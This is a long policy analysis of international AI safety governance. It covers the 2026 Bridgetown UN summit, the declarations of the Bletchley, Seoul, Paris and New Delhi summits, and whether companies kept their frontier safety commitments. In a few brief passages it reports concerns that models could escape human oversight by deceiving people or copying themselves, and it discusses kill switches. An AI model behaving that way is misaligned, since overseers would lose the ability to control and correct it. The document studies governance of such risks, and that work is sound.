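Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. It was far smaller than the Geneva events, with more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to a Chinese-language news report by 谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised AI at the General Assembly's annual debates in September, up from three in 2017. The UN forums can't take much credit for this growth in political interest, because AI itself changed so much in those years.

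The summit's Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity put heavy weight on capacity. It urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors so that each country could get a basic amount of computing power. It would be easy to check whether the chips had arrived, but somebody must first pay for them.

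Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. A Finnish minister said the summit had heeded a call from Finland's president and Norway's prime minister for control of frontier models, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

Guterres made the most ambitious request, asking governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Grenada Chronicle, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not afford to apply these measures. At the end of the summit he made the request more modest, calling on governments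 to begin discussions (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He repeated the appeal at the Security Council the next day and added that AI companies must be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

The timetable looks unrealistic. The Global Dialogue took just over a year to get from the resolution that created it to a non-binding summary. The New York session is the obvious place to discuss a framework, but it lasts two days and falls about six months before the deadline. A secretary-general can ask governments to negotiate but can't make them, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The UN had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke in Bridgetown. Governments might still agree on a short framework of shared terms and voluntary tests, but independent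 oversight of frontier models would require the countries that host the developers to give outsiders access.

### Does it help to include everyone?

One argument for universal forums is that they include countries that earlier discussions left out. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva session, about two-thirds of the delegations, had never taken part in any discussion on AI. AI may change these countries' labour markets, schools and elections as much as anyone's, but their governments had no say in the G7 or OECD principles. Officials may also be more willing to apply a rule at home if they helped write it, though neither UN forum has yet produced a rule that could test this.

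Wider membership also brings in facts that developers may lack. The UN's scientific panel noted in a paper for the Bridgetown summit that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Local testers are well placed to find such failures, and developers could act on their results without an agreement among governments.

The usual objection is that a text every government must accept will contain only what the most reluctant one accepts. This problem gets worse as more governments take part. If each independently has a 99% chance of accepting a particular clause, the chance that nobody objects is 82% among 20 governments and 19% among 163. Real negotiations can be easier than this because countries bargain in blocs, and many let a clause pass if they don't much care about it. But a powerful country is much less than 99% likely to accept a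 clause that goes against its interests. The NYU Center on International Cooperation accepts that the inclusiveness that makes the Dialogue legitimate also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance.

The need for consensus only partly explains the thin result in Geneva. Governments did not have to approve the co-chairs' summary line by line, so no single delegation could veto a sentence, although the co-chairs had good reason to avoid wording that a large country would reject in public. A majority vote might not have produced stricter rules for frontier models either, because governments as a group had ranked capacity-building above safety. Many of them want more AI sooner, and a forum in which each has an equal voice will reflect that. A universal forum may therefore steer AI towards wider use more readily than towards restraint.

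Such a forum is best suited to subjects on which no country gains by acting alone. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed that countries aim for a minimum level of compatibility between their systems by 2027. Chatham House suggests starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories, a common format for incident reports and tests that work in several languages. A developer from a small country could then show once, rather than ten times, that its product meets the rules. Chatham House also says that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful among other countries.

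Those other countries have some influence as customers. Asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency, Mottley said it should, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. In a video message, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that market access should depend on the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

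Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer that disliked Mottley's condition could stop selling there and lose little revenue, while Barbadians would lose the product. If 50 countries wrote the same condition into their contracts, building the switch would probably cost the developer less than leaving all of them. Each country is safer making the demand if it expects the others to do the same, and a meeting can create that expectation. The switch would protect buyers from a model that went wrong in use, but it would not change what the developer did before release.

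The Geneva session produced a plan, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", that would connect existing initiatives and let smaller coalitions move ahead on particular subjects. One expert in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor. Under such a plan, fifty willing countries would not need the consent of the other 143 UN members, so the most reluctant governments could not block them. The arrangement would lose some legitimacy, however, because a coalition that meets at the UN still represents only its own members.

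## What governments agreed at the AI summits

The AI Summit Series began in November 2023, when Britain hosted 27 other countries and the EU at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of frontier models. All of them, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint declaration. The declaration from India's summit in February 2026 does not contain the word "risk", and about three times as many governments and organisations have endorsed it.

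### What the texts promise

The governments at Bletchley warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or accident. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and said that companies building unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. They asked little of those companies in practice. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a think-tank briefing, describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit models for safety testing, but the declaration only lists testing among the ways to meet that responsibility. The governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, the only future date in the declaration.

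Governments met in Seoul in May 2024 and agreed on three documents, all reprinted in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which is more specific about danger than any other text from the summits. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

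The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. The UK government announced in a press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that nations had "signed up to developing proposals". The ministers' own wording was weaker. They had a plan to collaborate and an "ambition" to develop proposals.

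The Paris statement of February 2025 is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). On risk, the governments promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. They noted the voluntary commitments from the first two summits without adding to them, and did not mention weapons or loss of human control.

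The New Delhi text leaves out risk, safety and frontier models. At Bletchley, governments had called deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" especially urgent. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) seems to echo that wording, but it says "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, mostly to describe platforms and guidelines that the governments "take note of".

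| Summit | Endorsed by | Words on risk | Tasks with a date and a responsible party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None | UK government |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Capabilities that "could pose severe risks" | Two: threshold proposals and a scientific report, both before the Paris summit | Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
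| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | "risks of AI to information integrity" | None | Prime Minister of Canada |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, counting late additions | None | None | Embassy of India in Belgrade |

Not counting plans to meet again, there were two tasks, both set at Seoul, and they turned out differently. An independent group of scientists was to finish the International AI Safety Report before the Paris summit, and did. Twenty-seven governments and the EU were to work together on thresholds, but the Paris statement contains no proposals for any. They may have done some of the work elsewhere. But it is easier to hold a group with one job responsible for a missed deadline than 27 governments that can each wait for the others to act.

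Leaders change little in these texts once they arrive at the summit. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU member states had finished voting to endorse the Paris statement four days before the summit opened. A New Delhi draft dated 10 February 2026, in the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final version almost only in spelling and grammar. Officials negotiate the text in the weeks beforehand, and the summit probably affects it mainly by setting a deadline.

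### Who did not sign, and why

China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not join their statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported this without giving a reason. China could not sign the leaders' declaration because the hosts had invited it only to the ministerial meeting. At Bletchley, a separate session on safety testing brought leading AI companies together with ten countries and the EU, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not included, and the same governments later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. The most specific text on dangerous models was therefore agreed without the government that has the most influence over Chinese developers.

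The United States and Britain both did not sign the Paris statement, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, the Law Gazette reported. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data wondered whether Britain was instead trying to stay on good terms with President Trump and American investors, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

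The US did not formally explain its decision not to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that AI must stay free of ideological bias, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. The US had reportedly objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*. The Times reported that the US had also insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN, a claim repeated in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* The final statement omits existential risk but mentions AI's environmental impact and the UN.

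Four more countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

A year later the United States and Britain both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the US think tank IAPS. It could do both because the declaration required nothing of the United States. A signature is stronger evidence of agreement when a government had some reason to withhold it. The Bletchley declaration, in which the United States and China both accepted that frontier models might cause a catastrophe, is therefore better evidence than the New Delhi declaration, which many more countries endorsed.

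### How the host sets the agenda

The summit series has no permanent secretariat and no charter. The host names the event, chooses most of the guests and circulates the draft declaration, so the subject can change completely from one year to the next.

Britain convened the AI Safety Summit to find next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In Seoul, South Korea and its co-host Britain added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. France called its event the AI Action Summit. French officials told CSIS beforehand that safety would be one of five topics, and the organisers hoped the summit would boost investment in Europe's AI sector, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

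India's AI Impact Summit had seven themes, or "chakras", ranging from skills to energy efficiency. Automation threatens India's large technology services industry, and the country wants its own AI systems so that it does not depend completely on American or Chinese ones. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called the event "a monument to India's AI ambitions" and said the site was so large that some delegates flagged down buggies to cross it.

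The summits' guest lists grew along with their agendas. Britain invited about 100 delegates to Bletchley Park. France invited nearly 1,000, from about 90 countries, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people in New Delhi, but that figure includes visitors to a trade exhibition, so it exaggerates the growth of the diplomatic meeting. Still, a minister who wanted to question the head of an AI company about its tests had to compete with far more people for that person's time.

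Participating governments also influence the agenda, along with the hosts. Donald Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit, and his vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that his subject was "AI opportunity" rather than safety, the theme of the first summit, according to the Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as ‘most promising’ technology seen ‘in generations’*. Even a host as keen on safety as Britain would have struggled to get the Trump administration to sign another Bletchley Declaration.

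### A lost forum or a fairer one?

Critics of the change say that governments gave up the only forum devoted to frontier models just as the models were becoming more dangerous. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the AI risk researcher who wrote the RUSI commentary, attended the Paris summit. He says that companies moved their safety presentations to hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for them, and that the new scientific report was discussed in a back room. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that the Paris statement failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits.

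The gap between the discussions and the declaration was even wider in New Delhi. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said there that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and suggested an international body for AI modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. The declaration addressed neither point. OpenAI, which would have been subject to oversight, was asking for more of it than the governments were, although a company risks little by asking when it knows that Washington will refuse.

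Defenders of the later summits reply that the original forum was too narrow. Only three of the 28 countries at Bletchley were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), whereas seven African countries endorsed the Paris statement and twelve the New Delhi declaration. On this view, India "widened the lens" to include development and practical uses of AI, in the words of The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Most governments will never regulate a frontier developer but will have to decide whether to allow AI in their schools and hospitals. Governments ranked capacity-building above safety in the UN consultations that Tanner and colleagues describe, so the later summits may have reflected what most of them wanted.

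Some also thought the broader agenda was tougher on the industry. In an analysis of the Paris summit, eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, described it as very critical of AI monopolies and concluded that the technology giants should not have been pleased with it. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the statement mattered far less than the institutions and money that came out of Paris, such as Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest.

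The Seoul summit suggests that governments could broaden the agenda without neglecting severe risks. Its ministers covered innovation and inclusivity at length, and they were also more precise about dangerous capabilities than anyone at Bletchley. Critics are right that something was lost when the section on severe risks disappeared in Paris. It disappeared because the French hosts had other priorities and the new American government did not want it, not because more countries were invited.

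What governments had agreed before the Paris summit is also easy to exaggerate. The Bletchley Declaration had not bound them very tightly, since two changes of government and one change of host could undo it. CSIS wrote in 2024 that the declaration had firmly entrenched AI safety as a top policy concern, but in Paris, nine months after the Seoul summit, safety was a side event. Britain's new government, elected in July 2024, did not bring a stronger draft there that others would accept.

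### The summits as investment events

None of the four declarations specifies an amount of funding for safety. The sums announced alongside the later summits were for building and using AI. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund for European AI. For New Delhi, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost, whereas IAPS cites more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges plus $20 billion for technology start-ups. These accounts differ by at least $50 billion, so such totals are only rough.

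If the summits caused this spending, they steered AI towards faster development. But investors and presidents both gain from announcing data centres together, so an investor who has already decided to build one has reason to wait a few weeks and announce it at a summit. Investment in the United States also suggests that the spending did not depend on a summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that in the months before the Paris summit, investors committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI infrastructure in the United States alone, although no summit took place in that country.

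A summit could more plausibly affect where companies build. Suppose a company is choosing between sites in France and Spain, and the French government offers a faster grid connection because it wants a large investment figure to announce. If the company builds its data centre in France, the French economy benefits, but AI as a whole speeds up only if the Spanish site would have opened later or not at all. To test this, researchers would have to trace individual projects, check whether permits and contracts predate the summit, and see how much of the announced money investors have spent.

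Governments also used the summits to promote lighter regulation. In Paris, Macron said he favoured cutting red tape, and von der Leyen said the EU planned to do so. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act the following year. However, European leaders were already worried about falling behind the United States and China, and would have had the same reason to loosen the rules without the summit.

At the New Delhi summit, American officials presented a Tech Corps, which would send technical helpers abroad under a rebranded Peace Corps, and a scheme to include companies from partner countries in American AI exports. Both would spread American AI faster if they worked, but the export scheme builds on a programme that existed before the summit. The summit gave the officials a good audience of potential customers and may have led to some deals sooner.

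### Two proposals for repair

Velasco and colleagues anticipated this drift in a memo written shortly before the Paris summit. They warned that parallel initiatives could draw attention away from the series, and that adding topics such as misinformation and the future of work, as France planned to, could pull it into wider disputes like those over social media. They attributed part of the early success to the hosts' understanding of advanced AI, which later hosts might lack.

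Their remedy was to divide each summit in two. An inner group of countries with advanced AI industries or expertise, joined by the leading companies, would deal only with governing the most capable systems. A wider group would discuss the benefits of AI, on an agenda set by the host. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and a small permanent staff would keep track of governments' promises from one summit to the next. This might have helped with the threshold proposals promised in Seoul and due at the summit in France, since each host would have helped to plan the other's summit.

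In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues welcome the summit series' growth but find that it still depends on informal arrangements, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which limit its influence on policy. They again argue for dividing the summits. But a host pays for the event and has little reason to hand half of the agenda to others. An inner group would also need the United States, whose government has rejected global governance of AI, and China, which the earlier inner circle left out. Two of the people who wrote the original memo worked at Google DeepMind, so readers may want a second opinion on giving companies seats in the inner group.

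During the New Delhi summit, Chatham House predicted that the event would produce no meaningful agreement on governance because it was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". It recommended working out solutions in small expert or regional meetings, with countries such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland as champions, and using large gatherings later to win wider support. Scientists from rival countries may find it easier to agree on evidence at meetings that heads of state don't attend.

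The prediction was correct, but crowding is only part of the explanation. Bletchley was small and well focused, and its declaration gave nobody a task with a deadline either. Chatham House itself says international agreements have no chance without Washington and Beijing, and a small meeting in Singapore cannot consent on their behalf. Such a meeting could still prepare a tested proposal for governments to take up quickly after a serious accident, when they may be more willing to act than they were in New Delhi.

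### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the next summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre in June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI as its two priorities. Safety is back in the programme, though with more emphasis on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. The government has chosen Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the summit and recruit participants. Events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society will lead up to it.

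The Swiss say they want developing countries to take part and governance to be "operational", according to La Télé. They also want to promote Switzerland as a centre of research and innovation, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025). These aims are compatible, and CERN, where rival states have shared equipment and data for decades, is a useful background for seeking technical cooperation at a diplomatic event. One modest way to make governance operational would be to revive the threshold proposals from Seoul and give a named group a deadline for finishing them.

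The United Arab Emirates is due to hold the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), so whoever takes on such a task would report to a different host. The UAE has endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations and the ministers' statement from Seoul, so it is hard to tell from its record which kind of summit it would prefer.

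## Company pledges and whether they were kept

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own danger thresholds before the Paris summit. Governments set themselves the same deadline and missed it. Ten of the companies had published theirs by March 2025, including three that already had thresholds before the Seoul summit.

### How a summit gets companies to promise

Signing a pledge requires almost nothing of a company on the day. Refusing can be embarrassing, because the host publishes the list of signatories and journalists can see who is missing. Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the Seoul summit opened. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, named all 16 companies and quoted people from 13 of them. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft and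 OpenAI, so any large developer missing from it would have had to explain why.

The pledge also required companies to publish their safety policies before the next summit, in France, where their executives could expect to meet the same ministers and competitors again. A deadline like this probably helps most inside a company, where safety staff who want a policy can use it to get time from lawyers and engineers.

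These pressures are strongest on the day a company announces its pledge and have weakened by the time it has to deliver. By the deadline set in Seoul, companies were presenting their frameworks in hotels around Paris, as RUSI described, rather than to the ministers who had asked for them.

Four major developers had agreed earlier, at Bletchley Park, to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry pointed to the newer agreements reached in Seoul, which it said "speak for themselves".

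### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework describing which severe dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which has eight numbered items.

| Item | What the company promises | What the wording leaves open |
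|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release | Whether to assess them before and during training, which it does "as appropriate" |
| II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them with examples, and monitor how close its models come | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will protect unreleased models from theft | How strong the protection must be |
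| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model if it cannot reduce the risk enough | Who judges the remaining risk |
| V | To keep investing in its ability to do all this | How much |
| VI | To follow items I to V, and to assign responsibility and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it carries out the pledge, and to share more with governments | How much it may withhold as commercially sensitive or risky |
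| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its models and its conduct, "if at all" | Whether outsiders have any role |

Item IV contains the strongest promise. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for a model to guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus. If a new model can do this in tests, the company must add safeguards, such as filters that block these requests, and judge whether the remaining risk is below its threshold. The company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough. But the company also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and rates the filters, so it can avoid having to halt a model by setting the threshold high or overrating its safeguards.

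Companies may also change their approach later, as long as they announce the change and give their reasons.

Alongside the eight items, the companies affirmed a list of current best practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and helping users to recognise AI-generated images and sound. The list closely follows eight pledges that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, so evidence on whether companies kept those pledges is also relevant to the Seoul commitments.

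### Who has published a framework

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. The British government added new signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, lists the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table below sorts the signatories on that list by when they first published one.

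| First publication | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Around the Paris summit, early 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI (a draft) | 7 |
| A related document, but no framework on severe risks | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

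Eight of the 20 companies had therefore not published a framework, which was the easiest part of the pledge to check. The number of published frameworks was still twelve as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The gap matters more at Mistral and Zhipu, which develop large general-purpose models. Some of the companies that have not published a framework sounded enthusiastic at the time of the Seoul summit. In a statement under his name, Inflection's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, called the commitments a crucial step forward and looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the French summit.

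None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) published a framework, but Chinese companies made similar promises at home. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments arranged by a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. Five more signed an updated version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai the following July. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has argued that the Chinese commitments mirror those from Seoul, so the Seoul text may have influenced companies that never signed it. Chinese companies have also done less than they promised. Only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation, according to a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, cited by Zhang and colleagues.

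### How good the frameworks are

Each of the early frameworks that METR (2025) first studied named dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and committed the company to test for them. Each also described how the company would protect the model's weights and restrict its use as the model approached a threshold.

The frameworks agree mostly in structure. The Federation of American Scientists criticised them for vague thresholds and for safeguards that weren't cautious enough. A comparison described by Zhang and colleagues found that the documents vary in specificity and generally ignore what other industries have learned about managing risk. These weaknesses matter more now that some laws require frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria because legislators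 increasingly treat the documents as a way to hold companies to account.

A company can publish a safety framework and still perform badly on broader measures of safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has reviewers grade developers in six areas. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. Mistral had published no framework at the last count, and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge. But xAI had a framework and had told the institute that it had put most of it into practice, according to the institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). The grades reflect the judgement of reviewers chosen by a group that wants stricter rules, but they are still more informative than a company's answers about itself.

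### Did the Seoul summit cause the frameworks?

Two frameworks clearly predate the summit. Anthropic published one in September 2023, after working on it with METR, and OpenAI published the other that December. The British announcement asked companies to publish frameworks only "where they have not done so already", and OpenAI's own statement mentioned the framework it had adopted the year before. Both companies complied with this part of the pledge, but the pledge was not what made them publish.

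The Seoul summit's influence on Google DeepMind is harder to judge, because the company published its safety framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened. It may have wanted something to announce there. But such a document takes months to prepare, and two of its main competitors already had one, so the summit probably affected the timing more than the decision to publish. The Bletchley summit could likewise have influenced Anthropic and OpenAI, since it fell between their two publication dates.

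METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, listed three detailed frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 there were twelve. Meta published its framework on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit, and Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 followed within about a week, as did xAI with a draft. These companies have different products, owners and home countries, so they probably would not all have chosen the same fortnight without a common deadline.

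The dates are therefore good evidence that the Seoul pledge determined when these companies published, but weaker evidence that they would have published nothing without it. By late 2024 European officials were drafting a code that asked for similar documents, and companies could see that laws might follow. Microsoft and Amazon would probably have published something within a year or so even without the pledge. The pledge may have made more difference at G42, from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver, from South Korea, which had less reason to worry about European or American rules.

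All twelve frameworks on METR's list came from companies that signed. DeepSeek, which did not sign, has reportedly tested its models for dangers such as self-replication but has not disclosed the results. This fits the idea that signing made a difference, although companies that already planned to publish a framework had the least reason to refuse. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, seems to have published its framework before it signed.

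A framework must also change how a company builds or releases its models, and Anthropic's is the clearest example. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold in its framework. The framework changed the release, but Anthropic had written the first version eight months before companies signed the Seoul commitments.

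### Late and weakened promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, reviewed the pledge just after the deadline. It reported in February 2025 that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had missed at least one component (Midas Project, 2025). This strict test did not distinguish companies that missed one component from those that did nothing. Meta, for example, had published its framework two weeks earlier.

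xAI's draft covered only future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months, but took until August 2025. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute that year, xAI described its framework as substantially implemented, which left outsiders to decide whether to believe it.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge, *Time* reported. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI safety institute, had examined the model. The dispute was partly about timing. Item I requires a company to assess a model before releasing it, but the pledge sets no date for publishing the results.

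Some companies have also changed what they promise. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the danger had changed, and that it would announce the decision publicly and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Elm, the developer in the earlier example, would reason similarly, since it wants to hold back only if Fir does.

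In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems such as the risk of stopping alone, according to Zhang and colleagues. METR's policy director called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without anyone ever feeling obliged to stop.

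It is debatable whether Anthropic broke its Seoul pledge. The company announced and explained the change, as the pledge requires when an approach evolves. But dropping the promise to pause is hard to reconcile with item IV, under which a company must not develop a model whose risks it cannot keep below its threshold. Britain and South Korea appointed nobody to settle such questions. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks easily. The versions listed in METR's *Published company policies* show that Anthropic revised its framework four more times after dropping the pause, reaching version 3.4 later in 2026.

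### The White House pledges of 2023

The most thorough check on promises like these is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers an American precedent. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the White House persuaded 16 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI. The paper divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company gets a point for each indicator that is sufficiently supported by evidence it had published by the end of 2024.

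The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for large developers, and each scored at least 60%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies earned no points.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published, and just one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well but not say how, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some promises also had little relevance to some signatories, such as protecting unreleased weights at a company that mostly builds products on other developers' models. Because each indicator was scored all or nothing,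 a brief statement could earn as many points as an expensive programme.

The scores can't show whether the pledges changed anything either. OpenAI might have earned most of its 83% without making the White House pledges, and large companies have more staff to write the documents that earn points. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that companies report publicly, about six months after making a pledge, on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want future commitments to be more precise and to match each company's business.

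The Seoul pledge was better designed in one respect, because it called for a particular document by a particular date. Anyone could check it in an afternoon by counting the frameworks, while Wang and colleagues had to make 480 separate judgements to assess the White House pledges.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaires

The G7 tried to make companies' promises easier to compare. Under Japan's presidency, its members negotiated the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They endorsed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Its 11 actions include testing for risks before and after release, reporting what models can and cannot do, investing in security, and labelling AI-generated content where possible.

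At first, companies did not have to report on their pledges. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and assign responsibility for safety. The OECD publishes the answers online. About 20 organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

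This goes some way towards the disclosure that Wang and colleagues recommend. Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question, which is difficult with safety frameworks because each company organises its own differently. But participation is voluntary. Companies also describe their own conduct and no auditor checks what they write, so a careless company that writes confidently can look better than a cautious one that admits to gaps.

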